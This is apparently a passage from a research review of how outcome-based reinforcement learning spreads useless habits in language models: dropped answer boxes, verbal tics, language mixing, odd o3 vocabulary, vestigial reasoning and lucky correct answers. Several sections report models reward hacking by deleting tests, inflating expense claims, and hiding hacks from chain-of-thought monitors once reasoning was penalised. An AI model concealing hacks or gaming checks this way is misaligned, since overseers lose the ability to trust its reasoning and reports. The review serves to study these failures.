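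For the other runs, the paper reports where drift occurred but does not test a mechanism. Training did not clip updates, divide by response length or exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, which rules out bias from those rules. The differences between seeds are consistent with chance. In three sets of runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same problems, 0 of 12, 2 of 24 and 0 of 24 runs ended up drifted. The effect of the learning rate is also consistent with chance, because a higher rate makes every random step larger. Training Qwen3-0.6B at the normal rate produced only one drifted evaluation on the same 24 seeds used at the doubled rate. But a weak, steady push away from boxes would also move a model further at a higher rate.

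The drift's consistent direction is weaker evidence of a systematic cause than it seems, because this measure can only detect a loss of boxes. A model that already boxes nearly all of its answers also has little room to box more.

By the end of a long run with Qwen3-0.6B, 99% of the drifted model's responses hit the length limit, yet the lenient checker still marked 42.5% of its answers correct, so it was evidently crediting responses that the model never finished. Since the box normally comes at the end, a model that stops finishing its responses may also stop boxing its answers as a side effect. The length of the responses also counts against the idea that unboxed answers spread in this run because they saved space. Across the 12 seeds that allow a comparison, 36% of responses hit the limit after training with the lenient checker and 24% after training with the strict one.

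Unboxed answers are therefore a good candidate for a hitchhiking behaviour, but this is unproven. To test it, researchers would have to stop responses just before the answer, have the model finish each one with and without a box, and compare the scores under lenient grading. They could then train on random rewards to see whether boxes disappear even when rewards don't depend on what the model does.

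A faulty scorer produced a very different result in a pilot experiment in the same paper. Singh and colleagues replaced the answer checker with a model that graded the steps of a solution. Boxes almost vanished, at 0.005 per response, and accuracy collapsed to 4.3%. Restoring the reward for correct answers did not prevent the collapse.

### Stock phrases shared by many models

Other studies measure tics in finished models. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a baseline of human writing and ranked the words each model overused. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the models. Phrases like "her voice barely a whisper" were among the 40 most overused three-word patterns for 46 of them.

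66 models are very unlikely to have picked up the same word by coincidence. But models can share a useless habit because they learned from similar text or because similar graders scored them, so their sharing the word does not show that it helped any of them.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in its collection of AI-written English and 7 times per million in comparable human text. The longer "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the AI text and never in the human text. The phrase appears mainly in text from instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. It is rare or absent in text from base models, which lack this training.

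This makes ordinary pretraining an unlikely source, but instruction tuning can include both imitation and reinforcement learning. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* suggests that developers often tune their models on text from other companies' models, which would pass the phrase along. A model that picked it up this way would have the habit before any reinforcement learning. This wouldn't explain how the phrase became common in the model that supplied the text.

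One possible cause of verbal tics is that scorers prefer them. Wu and colleagues, in their review of verbal tics, cite a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward of 21 words that became more common in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models pointed to preference training as a plausible contributor, but an exploratory experiment with human readers did not settle the mechanism. The evidence on routine agreement is more direct. Sharma and colleagues, whose research the review also covers, found that responses matching a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings. Training can therefore reward agreement even when it makes an answer less truthful.

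The review defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. It proposes measuring the share of responses that contain the expression and the share in which at least one use is unnecessary. The second measure better separates tics from useful repetition, but it still cannot identify a hitchhiking behaviour, because a word such as "delve" may seem needless to readers and still raise the grader's score. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

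### Changes in length

Training can change the length of responses for any of the same reasons. In one set of Singh and colleagues' runs with the 380-token limit, ordinary GRPO reduced the share of responses that hit the limit from 74% to 22%. Finishing within the limit makes a right answer more likely, so brevity helped there. The longer answers of early RLHF were closer to a case of scorer preference, and wrong answers grew longer under the original GRPO formula at least partly because the training rule was biased.

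Longer responses have more room for tics, so Wu and colleagues recommend reporting length alongside every count. It is unclear from the published goblin percentages whether OpenAI adjusted for length, but the 78-fold difference between Nerdy and the rest of ChatGPT is far too large for length to explain.

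## Mixed languages and unreadable words in reasoning

When a program checks only the final answer, the reward does not depend on whether anyone can read the reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from a base model, and the model's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed languages. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, sometimes repeated words such as "illusions" and "marinade" with no apparent meaning. Training could have reinforced either habit just because it appeared alongside correct answers, but there is evidence that mixing languages sometimes helps a model find the answer.

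### The language-consistency reward

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, to make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. For an English question, reasoning with 950 English words out of 1,000 scores 0.95.

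So the developers created a scorer preference on purpose. If training adds this score to a correctness reward of 0 or 1, a rollout with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05. Mixing languages would then have to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points to outweigh the penalty.

The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), tests the language-consistency reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

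DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero may have mixed languages because its pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English. That data explains how the model could write both languages, but not why mixing increases during reinforcement learning, after pretraining has ended.

The small loss in coding doesn't prove that mixing languages was useful, because penalizing a useless habit can also weaken useful reasoning that depends on the same weights. Mixing may also have been useful even though mathematics scores stayed level, since a model penalized throughout training can learn to do the same work in one language.

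### When mixing appears during training

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) posed the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and English and counted switches between the two languages in the answers, ignoring formulas and standard mathematical names. The table gives the share of Chinese problems on which each model switched at least once.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch |
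|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and RLHF | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and RLHF | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR and the consistency reward | 27.1% |

On English problems, none of these models switched languages more than 0.6% of the time. Even QwQ-32B-Preview wrote only about 4% of its tokens in another language when the problems were in Chinese.

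Li and colleagues argue that imitation and RLHF suppress mixing because people write and prefer text in one language, while RLVR does not favor single-language text. They call this conclusion preliminary because the models differ in more than one stage of training. In their tests, R1-Zero also mixed languages less than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. The discrepancy may be due to Li and colleagues always taking the model's most likely next token.

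They also followed a single model through training. Tina-Open-RS1 is a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and then trained with GRPO. Its answers to English problems mixed languages more and more often:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
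| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced language mixing because mixed responses scored higher. The comparison is too coarse to establish this, because language switches could be more common in successful responses without contributing to them, like the useless word "Easy" in the earlier example. The samples also look small. Every share is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint, with only nine in a single language at step 1,200. Those nine did slightly better than the mixed ones, but by step 1,800 there were no single-language responses left to compare.

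The starting rate of 25% is also surprising, because the two larger distilled R1 models that Li and colleagues tested never mixed languages on English problems. The striking growth in mixing may be specific to this model.

### Forcing a model to use one language

Banning language switching is a better test of whether switching helps. Li and colleagues blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese version of MATH-500, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On 118 fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same ban raised accuracy. They suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on such problems but still switches to English out of habit.

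The researchers acknowledge that the ban itself can lower accuracy, because it forces the model to write words it would not otherwise have written. A useful control would block Chinese words that the model was as likely to write as the banned words. The examination result shows that the ban does not always lower accuracy, but it does not show how much of the loss on MATH-500 came from these forced word choices.

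Li and colleagues also tested switches one at a time, comparing the finished answer with and without each switch. Of the 2,144 switches in their MATH-500 test set, 1,699 made no difference to whether the answer was right, 241 helped and 204 hurt. The researchers had forced some of these switches at points where the model's choice of language was uncertain.

Each comparison used only one continuation. A switch that only changed the continuation at random would correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, in roughly equal numbers. The small surplus of helpful switches is therefore weak evidence that switching helps on average.

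Some switches have an obvious advantage. The English word "undefined" takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two and is more ambiguous. Others look like borrowed formats, such as "Final Answer" at the end of a Chinese solution. When the model was stuck on a problem, it sometimes changed language completely, and often still failed to solve it.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether a language switch would help or hurt. They then blocked switches predicted to hurt and forced those predicted to help. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination problems, though the gains varied considerably between random splits of the data. If these gains are real, outcome rewards had reinforced a habit of switching without teaching the model when to switch.

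Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xie and colleagues in which mixing languages harmed a smaller model's reasoning, but that study covered only one set of logic puzzles. In mathematics, penalizing mixing during training, as DeepSeek did, gave a different result from banning it in a finished model. A model may come to depend on a habit that it could have learned to do without, which would explain both results, although the experiments used different models.

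### The vocabulary of o3

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe a vocabulary stranger than a mix of recognizable languages in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026). They studied versions of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common during training, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or overseeing the model from outside the task's story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms. The words had a fairly consistent use, unlike a meaningless tic, though an ordinary reader might miss it.

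Other passages are harder to interpret. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes o3 writing "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" while deciding how to answer. OpenAI describes reasoning that contains words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" as degenerate.

The two kinds of odd language may come from different stages of training. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about unreadable reasoning, Schoen reports that the extreme repetitions were largely absent before o3's safety training, which included imitating written reasoning. He says words like "watchers" had already shifted in meaning during reinforcement learning. He compared successive versions of one model, so the timing suggests that safety training caused the repetitions but doesn't prove it. If he is right, outcome rewards are a poor explanation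 for the repetitions, which are o3's best-known unreadable text.

### A disputed study of illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tried to measure the problem across several models. Its author, who posts as Jozdien, had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each. GPT-4o then rated the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.3, and the paper reported that 29.4% of responses scored above 7.

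The result for R1 did not hold up. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model:

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No response from the second host scored above 5. On the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. The original host had probably set up the model incorrectly, and Jozdien accepted that this had contaminated the results. Much of the gibberish therefore came from a fault in running the model rather than from a habit that training had reinforced. Li and colleagues accessed the DeepSeek models through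 the same intermediary service, which is another reason for caution about their comparison of R1-Zero and R1.

Jozdien also tested whether legibility matters by collecting 100 responses to each of 100 questions. Overall, legible responses were about as accurate as illegible ones, although they did better on some questions and worse on others. This doesn't show whether the unreadable passages contributed to the answers, because Jozdien compared whole responses without removing anything from them.

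The grader is another source of error. Jozdien received feedback that the grader had scored some legible reasoning poorly because it was hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also discusses the limits of using a model as the judge, and reports difficulty reproducing in open models the illegibility seen in OpenAI's models.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for odd reasoning text, and more than one may apply to the same model. These explanations predict different results when someone removes the odd text or rewrites it in plain language.

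| Explanation | Effect of removing or rewriting the text | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drift | Little change in accuracy | Different oddities under different seeds, if chance caused them |
| Real usefulness | Removing it lowers accuracy | More odd text where it helps |
| Compression under length limits | Plain wording works but takes more tokens | More odd text when training penalizes length |
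| Pressure from monitoring | Plain wording works as well | More odd text when a monitor affects the reward |
| Mixed pretraining data | Rewriting changes little | Oddities that resemble human writing |

*The unintelligibility is ours* examines how DeepSeek V3.2 solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the names. Compression seems a natural explanation, because the model's developers penalized long reasoning, but abbreviating can use more tokens. "Dog" takes one token, while "Dg" takes two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out.

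The abbreviations save letters, as they would in a person's notes, but not tokens. Leaving out verbs does save tokens, so a length penalty could favour the whole style of hurried notes, including the wasteful abbreviations.

Pretraining data probably supplied that style. The same post shows a Chinese phrase in which one character is wrong but sounds the same as the right one. A person typing Chinese phonetically can easily make this mistake, but a model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from human writing. This is good evidence of where the shorthand came from, but it doesn't explain why training made the shorthand more or less common, and it doesn't account for "illusions".

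**Monitoring** is the explanation with the most serious implications, because it would mean that attempts to catch misbehaviour made the reasoning harder to read. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that OpenAI penalized o3 for openly discussing reward hacking. A commenter replies that OpenAI knew the danger of such training before it built o3. The commenter also cites research in which monitors could detect misbehaviour from o3's reasoning about as well as from comparable models' reasoning, despite the odd words.

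1a3orn points out that o3 used "marinade", if anything, more often when solving science problems than in tests of misbehaviour. The reverse would be expected if o3 used strange words to hide its intentions. Training can also put indirect pressure on reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning, even if the monitor never sees that reasoning. This is another effect of shared weights, but it would tend to make reasoning look harmless rather than strange.

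Rewarding a model for unreadable reasoning does not easily produce a useful private language. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a researcher rewarded a small model for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics. The model sometimes fooled the monitor that checked its reasoning. After the researcher strengthened the monitor, about 4,000 training steps did not produce reasoning that was both unreadable and helpful. A larger model might succeed, but the result makes it less likely that such a language emerges easily by accident.

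**Useless drift** includes hitchhiking, where training reinforces a useless habit because it appeared in a successful attempt. 1a3orn gives the example of a model that reasons well, then stumbles and repeats a word, and still succeeds. Like Karpathy's complaint, this example describes a single update. For the repetition to spread, it would still take chance, shared weights, a bundled choice or a biased training rule.

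Meta's report on its Code World Model, which Schoen quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's post, comes closest to describing the process in a real training run. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became less common early in reinforcement learning. It could increase later, when training reinforced some successful attempts that contained it, especially on software tasks. That fits hitchhiking, but we can't tell from the quoted passage which of these causes let gibberish increase even though it usually lowered the reward.

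A penalty for departing from a reference model should slow such drift. DeepSeek used one when training R1 but, according to the *Nature* supplement, periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Each replacement preserved any odd habits the model had acquired by then, so the penalty no longer pulled it back to its original style.

The strange words could be useful even if they don't express a thought. 1a3orn suggests that a run of filler could help a model break out of a repetitive line of reasoning. In one transcript, o3 repeated several words more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and returned to the question. The repetition may have helped it start afresh, or it may have been a malfunction that the model recovered from.

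Jozdien expects that removing the strange words would make a model slightly worse, but notes that the altered text would also be unfamiliar to it, so a drop in performance would not show whether the words themselves help. A better experiment would be to stop the reasoning at the end of an odd passage, have the model continue from there many times, and then repeat this with the passage translated into plain English, and again with unrelated filler of the same length.

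If the translation worked as well as the original, the odd wording would not matter. If the filler also worked as well, the content would not matter either, though the extra tokens might. Leaving the passage out would test whether they do.

### Readability in newer models

Language mixing has not declined steadily across later OpenAI models. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes figures from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5 and 0.012% in a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in otherwise English sentences, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into loops. These models predate GPT-6, so the figures don't show how readable the newest models' reasoning is.

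The trend does not extend to every developer. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist argues that o3 is an outlier, and that reasoning from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other developers is much closer to ordinary English. Some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had much more reinforcement learning. Schoen replies that their developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable without saying so. According to nostalgebraist, for instance, Anthropic directly rewarded readable or otherwise desirable reasoning in its models before Claude 4.5, and the Claude 4.5 models still began by imitating reasoning from earlier ones.

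 Such supervision need not have targeted readability to affect it.

Models can also learn strange language by training on another model's reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use one model's reasoning to train smaller models. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* suspect that OpenAI trained some GPT-5 models on reasoning from o3, which would explain why words like "marinade" and "illusions" reappeared in those models. If so, the models could have picked up these words before any reinforcement learning on their own reasoning.

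## Unneeded and mistaken steps that end in right answers

Reasoning in plain English can be as useless as a string of odd words. A model may reach the right answer after writing a careful analysis that the answer does not depend on, or despite making a mistake. A program that checks only the answer gives both rollouts a reward of 1.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares unneeded reasoning to a vestigial organ, which a species keeps after the organ has lost its function. Early in training, writing a step down may help a model get the answer right, so reward strengthens the step. Later the model may learn to find the answer in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. The written step then makes no difference to the reward, so training does not push the model to drop it.

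The average push on inert tokens is zero, so a step that has become inert tends to stay about as common as it was. A vestigial step is not a hitchhiking behaviour in the strict sense, because it helped earn the reward while it was spreading. The useless "Easy" in the earlier example shows that correlation with right answers is not enough for training to reinforce a piece of text, although the post suggests that it is.

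The post's main evidence is a loan-approval test that Andy Arditi and colleagues had built. A model reads an application, writes an analysis and recommends approving or rejecting it. It earns reward for following an unstated rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, Arditi forced the model to give its recommendation immediately.

| Condition | Recommendations that follow the rule |
|---|---|
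| With written reasoning | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the model can do without its reasoning most of the time, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. The figures support a weaker claim. If the rule approves half of the applicants, random guesses would match it 50% of the time, so the model kept only about half to two thirds of its lead over chance. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the loss, because changing the prompt recovered almost 8 points. But the model may also have used its reasoning to reach some answers. The post notes that a model could learn to include some indicator in its analysis of Canadian applicants and rely on it when answering. Researchers could test this by replacing the analysis with one written for an applicant of another nationality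 and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

In the loan test, Arditi and colleagues also found that training made models mention the relevant attribute more often under some rules and less often under others. Before training, a model that mentions an applicant's income will usually favour high earners. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, mentioning income leads to right answers, and training tends to make such mentions more common. If the rule is to approve those with a negative net income, mentioning income leads to wrong answers, and training tends to suppress it. The finished model's reasoning therefore partly reflects what led to right answers early in training.

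### Objections to the vestigial account

One commenter doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers penalized length, tested the model on inputs like those in training, and rewarded only the outcome, and argued that the post's examples don't meet these conditions. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), according to the post, a model found the answer to a multiple-choice question leaked in its prompt and made up other reasons for choosing it. The commenter considered such a prompt an unusual input. The post's author replied that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had trained and tested the model in the same environment.

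They agreed that a length penalty would discourage useless text. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a useless passage of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1, so the average push on it is negative. The post's author expects that such a penalty would eventually eliminate all the reasoning in the loan test, but advises against it because a model might learn to hide more of its reasoning in fewer words. The author also thinks vestigial text is somewhat useful as a record of how the model used to reason, as fossils are to biologists.

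Another commenter asked about problems a model cannot solve in a single forward pass, such as a proof that takes 20 lines. The author suggested that a model might learn to do five lines' worth of work in each pass and still write all 20. This is possible, but no one in the discussion reported an experiment on it.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested a wider range of tasks. They cut a model's reasoning off after each token k and made the model answer at that point. Let p(k) be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p(T) the probability after the full reasoning. Then

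> causal importance of reasoning = average over all k of [ divergence between p(k) and p(T) ]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the probability stays at 25% until the end of the reasoning and then jumps to 100%, the score is about 0.55 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.38 with natural ones. If the model is certain from the start, the score is 0. If the jump comes a tenth of the way through, the score is only about 0.05 in base 2. A low score can therefore also mean that the reasoning had a short, useful opening and then a long, useless remainder.

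Forcing an early answer puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, as it did in the loan test. Here that would tend to raise the score by making early answers differ more from the final one. Low scores are therefore more trustworthy than high ones.

A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. A program deletes the answer from the text, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, guesses it from what remains, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two guesses agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

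Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 puzzles and other tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections that its answer depended on. In a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its accuracy could rise while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

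Tasks with low scores before training tended to have low scores afterwards, so the written reasoning in those tasks may never have mattered much. Reasoning is more likely to be vestigial, meaning that it had a function and lost it, in the tasks where its causal importance fell.

Yu and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies finished about 5 points ahead of the reasoning models on average, but on the other tasks they finished 18 points behind. This experiment avoids the main weakness of the loan test, because the copies had practised answering directly. It is good evidence that reasoning was unnecessary on some tasks and valuable on others, at least for a small model.

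For eight of the tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate a few worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, without showing it the final answers. They then applied RLVR as before. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

| Explanations imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
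| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off near 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets. The model could apparently learn to use written reasoning on these tasks, but rarely found a good way to do so by itself.

Adding either score to the outcome reward also generally raised both scores, while accuracy stayed about the same. Like DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, this is a preference deliberately built into the scorer, and a model could exploit it. For example, a model could raise its causal importance score just by committing to an answer later. But rewarding causal importance also tended to raise sufficiency, which later commitment alone would not explain.

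### When a penalty changes the text but not the behaviour

A model's reasoning can also stop matching its behaviour when a scorer rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

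During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer saw the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

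In the loan test, by contrast, no scorer rewarded or penalized the analysis itself, and the text stayed while its influence on the answer faded. Google's penalty meant that silence earned more reward, so the text changed in direct response to reward rather than through hitchhiking.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses an OpenAI experiment that may combine the two effects. A model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When training rewarded only the outcome, the model planned the deletion openly and briefly. When a monitor penalized such plans, it wrote what looked like a long attempt at the task and then deleted the tests. The post speculates that the attempt was left over from when the model was trying to solve the task, and that the penalty kept the model from learning to start with the deletion. Nobody has checked this explanation against the model's reasoning at successive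 stages of that run.

A commenter reports a similar experiment with expense claims. The reward favoured larger payments and penalized explicit plans to lie. The model learned to inflate the numbers while writing innocent reasoning, and kept inflating them after the commenter deleted that reasoning. The commenter could not produce a case in which the misbehaviour needed written planning and still got past the monitor.

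### How a flawed derivation reaches the right answer

Some mistakes give the right answer because of the particular numbers in a problem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which examines students' work, gives the example of (−8) − (−5). Some students reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and the result is negative, so they get the correct answer, −3. The same rule would give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the 61 cases in which flawed reasoning led to a right answer. An equation like 2y = 24 almost never produced such a case, because misunderstanding it does not accidentally give 12.

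In other problems, many different calculations lead to the same answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a model that had to count how many modes of a physical system lay below a threshold. It calculated the modes incorrectly, but the right number still fell below the threshold. Wrong reasoning is even more likely to reach the right answer on multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions, and warns that the model could earn the reward by choosing the right letter after illogical reasoning.

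A checker can also miss an error. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models calculated probabilities, and the checker rounded answers to the nearest 0.01. Solutions with arithmetic errors often passed. An error that changes only the fourth decimal place usually doesn't change the reward, so on average training does little to remove it.

### How common flawed successes are

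Right answers from flawed reasoning are often called false positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) counted them in the answers of four leading models of the time.

| Model | False positives among right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 (48%) |

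These rates are far from typical, because the researchers picked 32 questions on which every right answer from another model had been a false positive. The samples are also small, so the true rate for GPT-5-thinking on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%.

How common the problem looks also depends on what counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 24 responses that reached the right answer but contained a reasoning error, and found that only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Many reasoning models try an idea, find it wrong and correct it, as the model in the bits puzzle did with its false 20. Counting every such error as a false positive would greatly exaggerate the problem. The paper's raters disagreed most about this kind of exploratory reasoning.

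*PRIME* (2026) offers indirect evidence that false positives affect training. It compares RLVR that checks only the answer with a version that also requires a derivation another model judges consistent. Requiring consistency raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. *PRIME* attributes the difference to lucky guesses that the ordinary reward had reinforced. That is plausible, but the judge also supplies extra information about every solution, which could raise accuracy even if lucky guesses were rare.

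### Why outcome rewards usually favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that flawed successes do not prevent training from improving a model's reasoning. Their argument rests on one condition, that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If the two success rates are α and β, and a share p of the rollouts is sound, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

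> sound reasoning: (1 − p) × (α − β) / standard deviation of the rewards
>
> flawed reasoning: −p × (α − β) / standard deviation of the rewards

Whenever α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound rollouts and negative for flawed ones. Consider a problem on which 20% of rollouts are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are flawed and succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 42%, and 57% of the successes come from flawed reasoning. Each flawed success gets an advantage of +1.18, but most flawed rollouts fail, so their average advantage is −0.24, compared with +0.97 for sound rollouts. The earlier answer to Karpathy's complaint therefore also applies to whole derivations.

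The formulas aren't specific to logic, and Wen and colleagues also apply them to length. If long responses succeed more often than short ones, training favours long responses. The researchers suggest this could explain why models overthink simple problems.

Wen and colleagues modified Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer, to measure directly whether reasoning is sound. Their CoT-Pass@K also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. If four of eight attempts have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning, two attempts drawn at random have a 79% chance of including a right answer and a 25% chance of including the one with sound reasoning.

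The distinction matters for a dispute about what RLVR teaches. Earlier researchers had found that a base model, given enough attempts, solves at least as many problems as the same model does after RLVR. They inferred that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. But answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

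Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using another model to judge each derivation several times. The base model caught up in Pass@K, but the trained model stayed well ahead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and a third test, which included many physics problems, showed no improvement. The judge model had only 8 billion parameters and sometimes gave contradictory verdicts, although the researchers checked some by hand.

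*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes what models write without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' result, because a model can write sound derivations more often without representing mistakes differently.

### Where the argument fails

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases may sometimes lead to right answers by coincidence, and that training could then reinforce those biases. If the only subtraction problems in training resemble (−8) − (−5), the students' false rule always works. Training then favours it over a sound method with an occasional slip, which succeeds less often. Adding problems like (−5) − (−8), where the false rule fails, reverses this. Guessable answers and weak tests also raise β, the chance that wrong reasoning reaches a right answer, which narrows the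 advantage of sound reasoning even if it doesn't reverse it.

The argument also treats all flawed reasoning as one group. Even when sound reasoning has the higher success rate, a particular flawed method can gain:

| Method | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 20% | 90% | +0.93 |
| A common shortcut | 30% | 70% | +0.52 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 50% | 10% | −0.68 |

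The overall success rate here is 44%, and the shortcut succeeds more often than that, so training strengthens it. Training starts to weaken it only once the overall success rate passes 70%. By then the model may use the shortcut so often that it seldom tries anything else. Reducing the credit given to very unlikely tokens would not help, because the shortcut is common.

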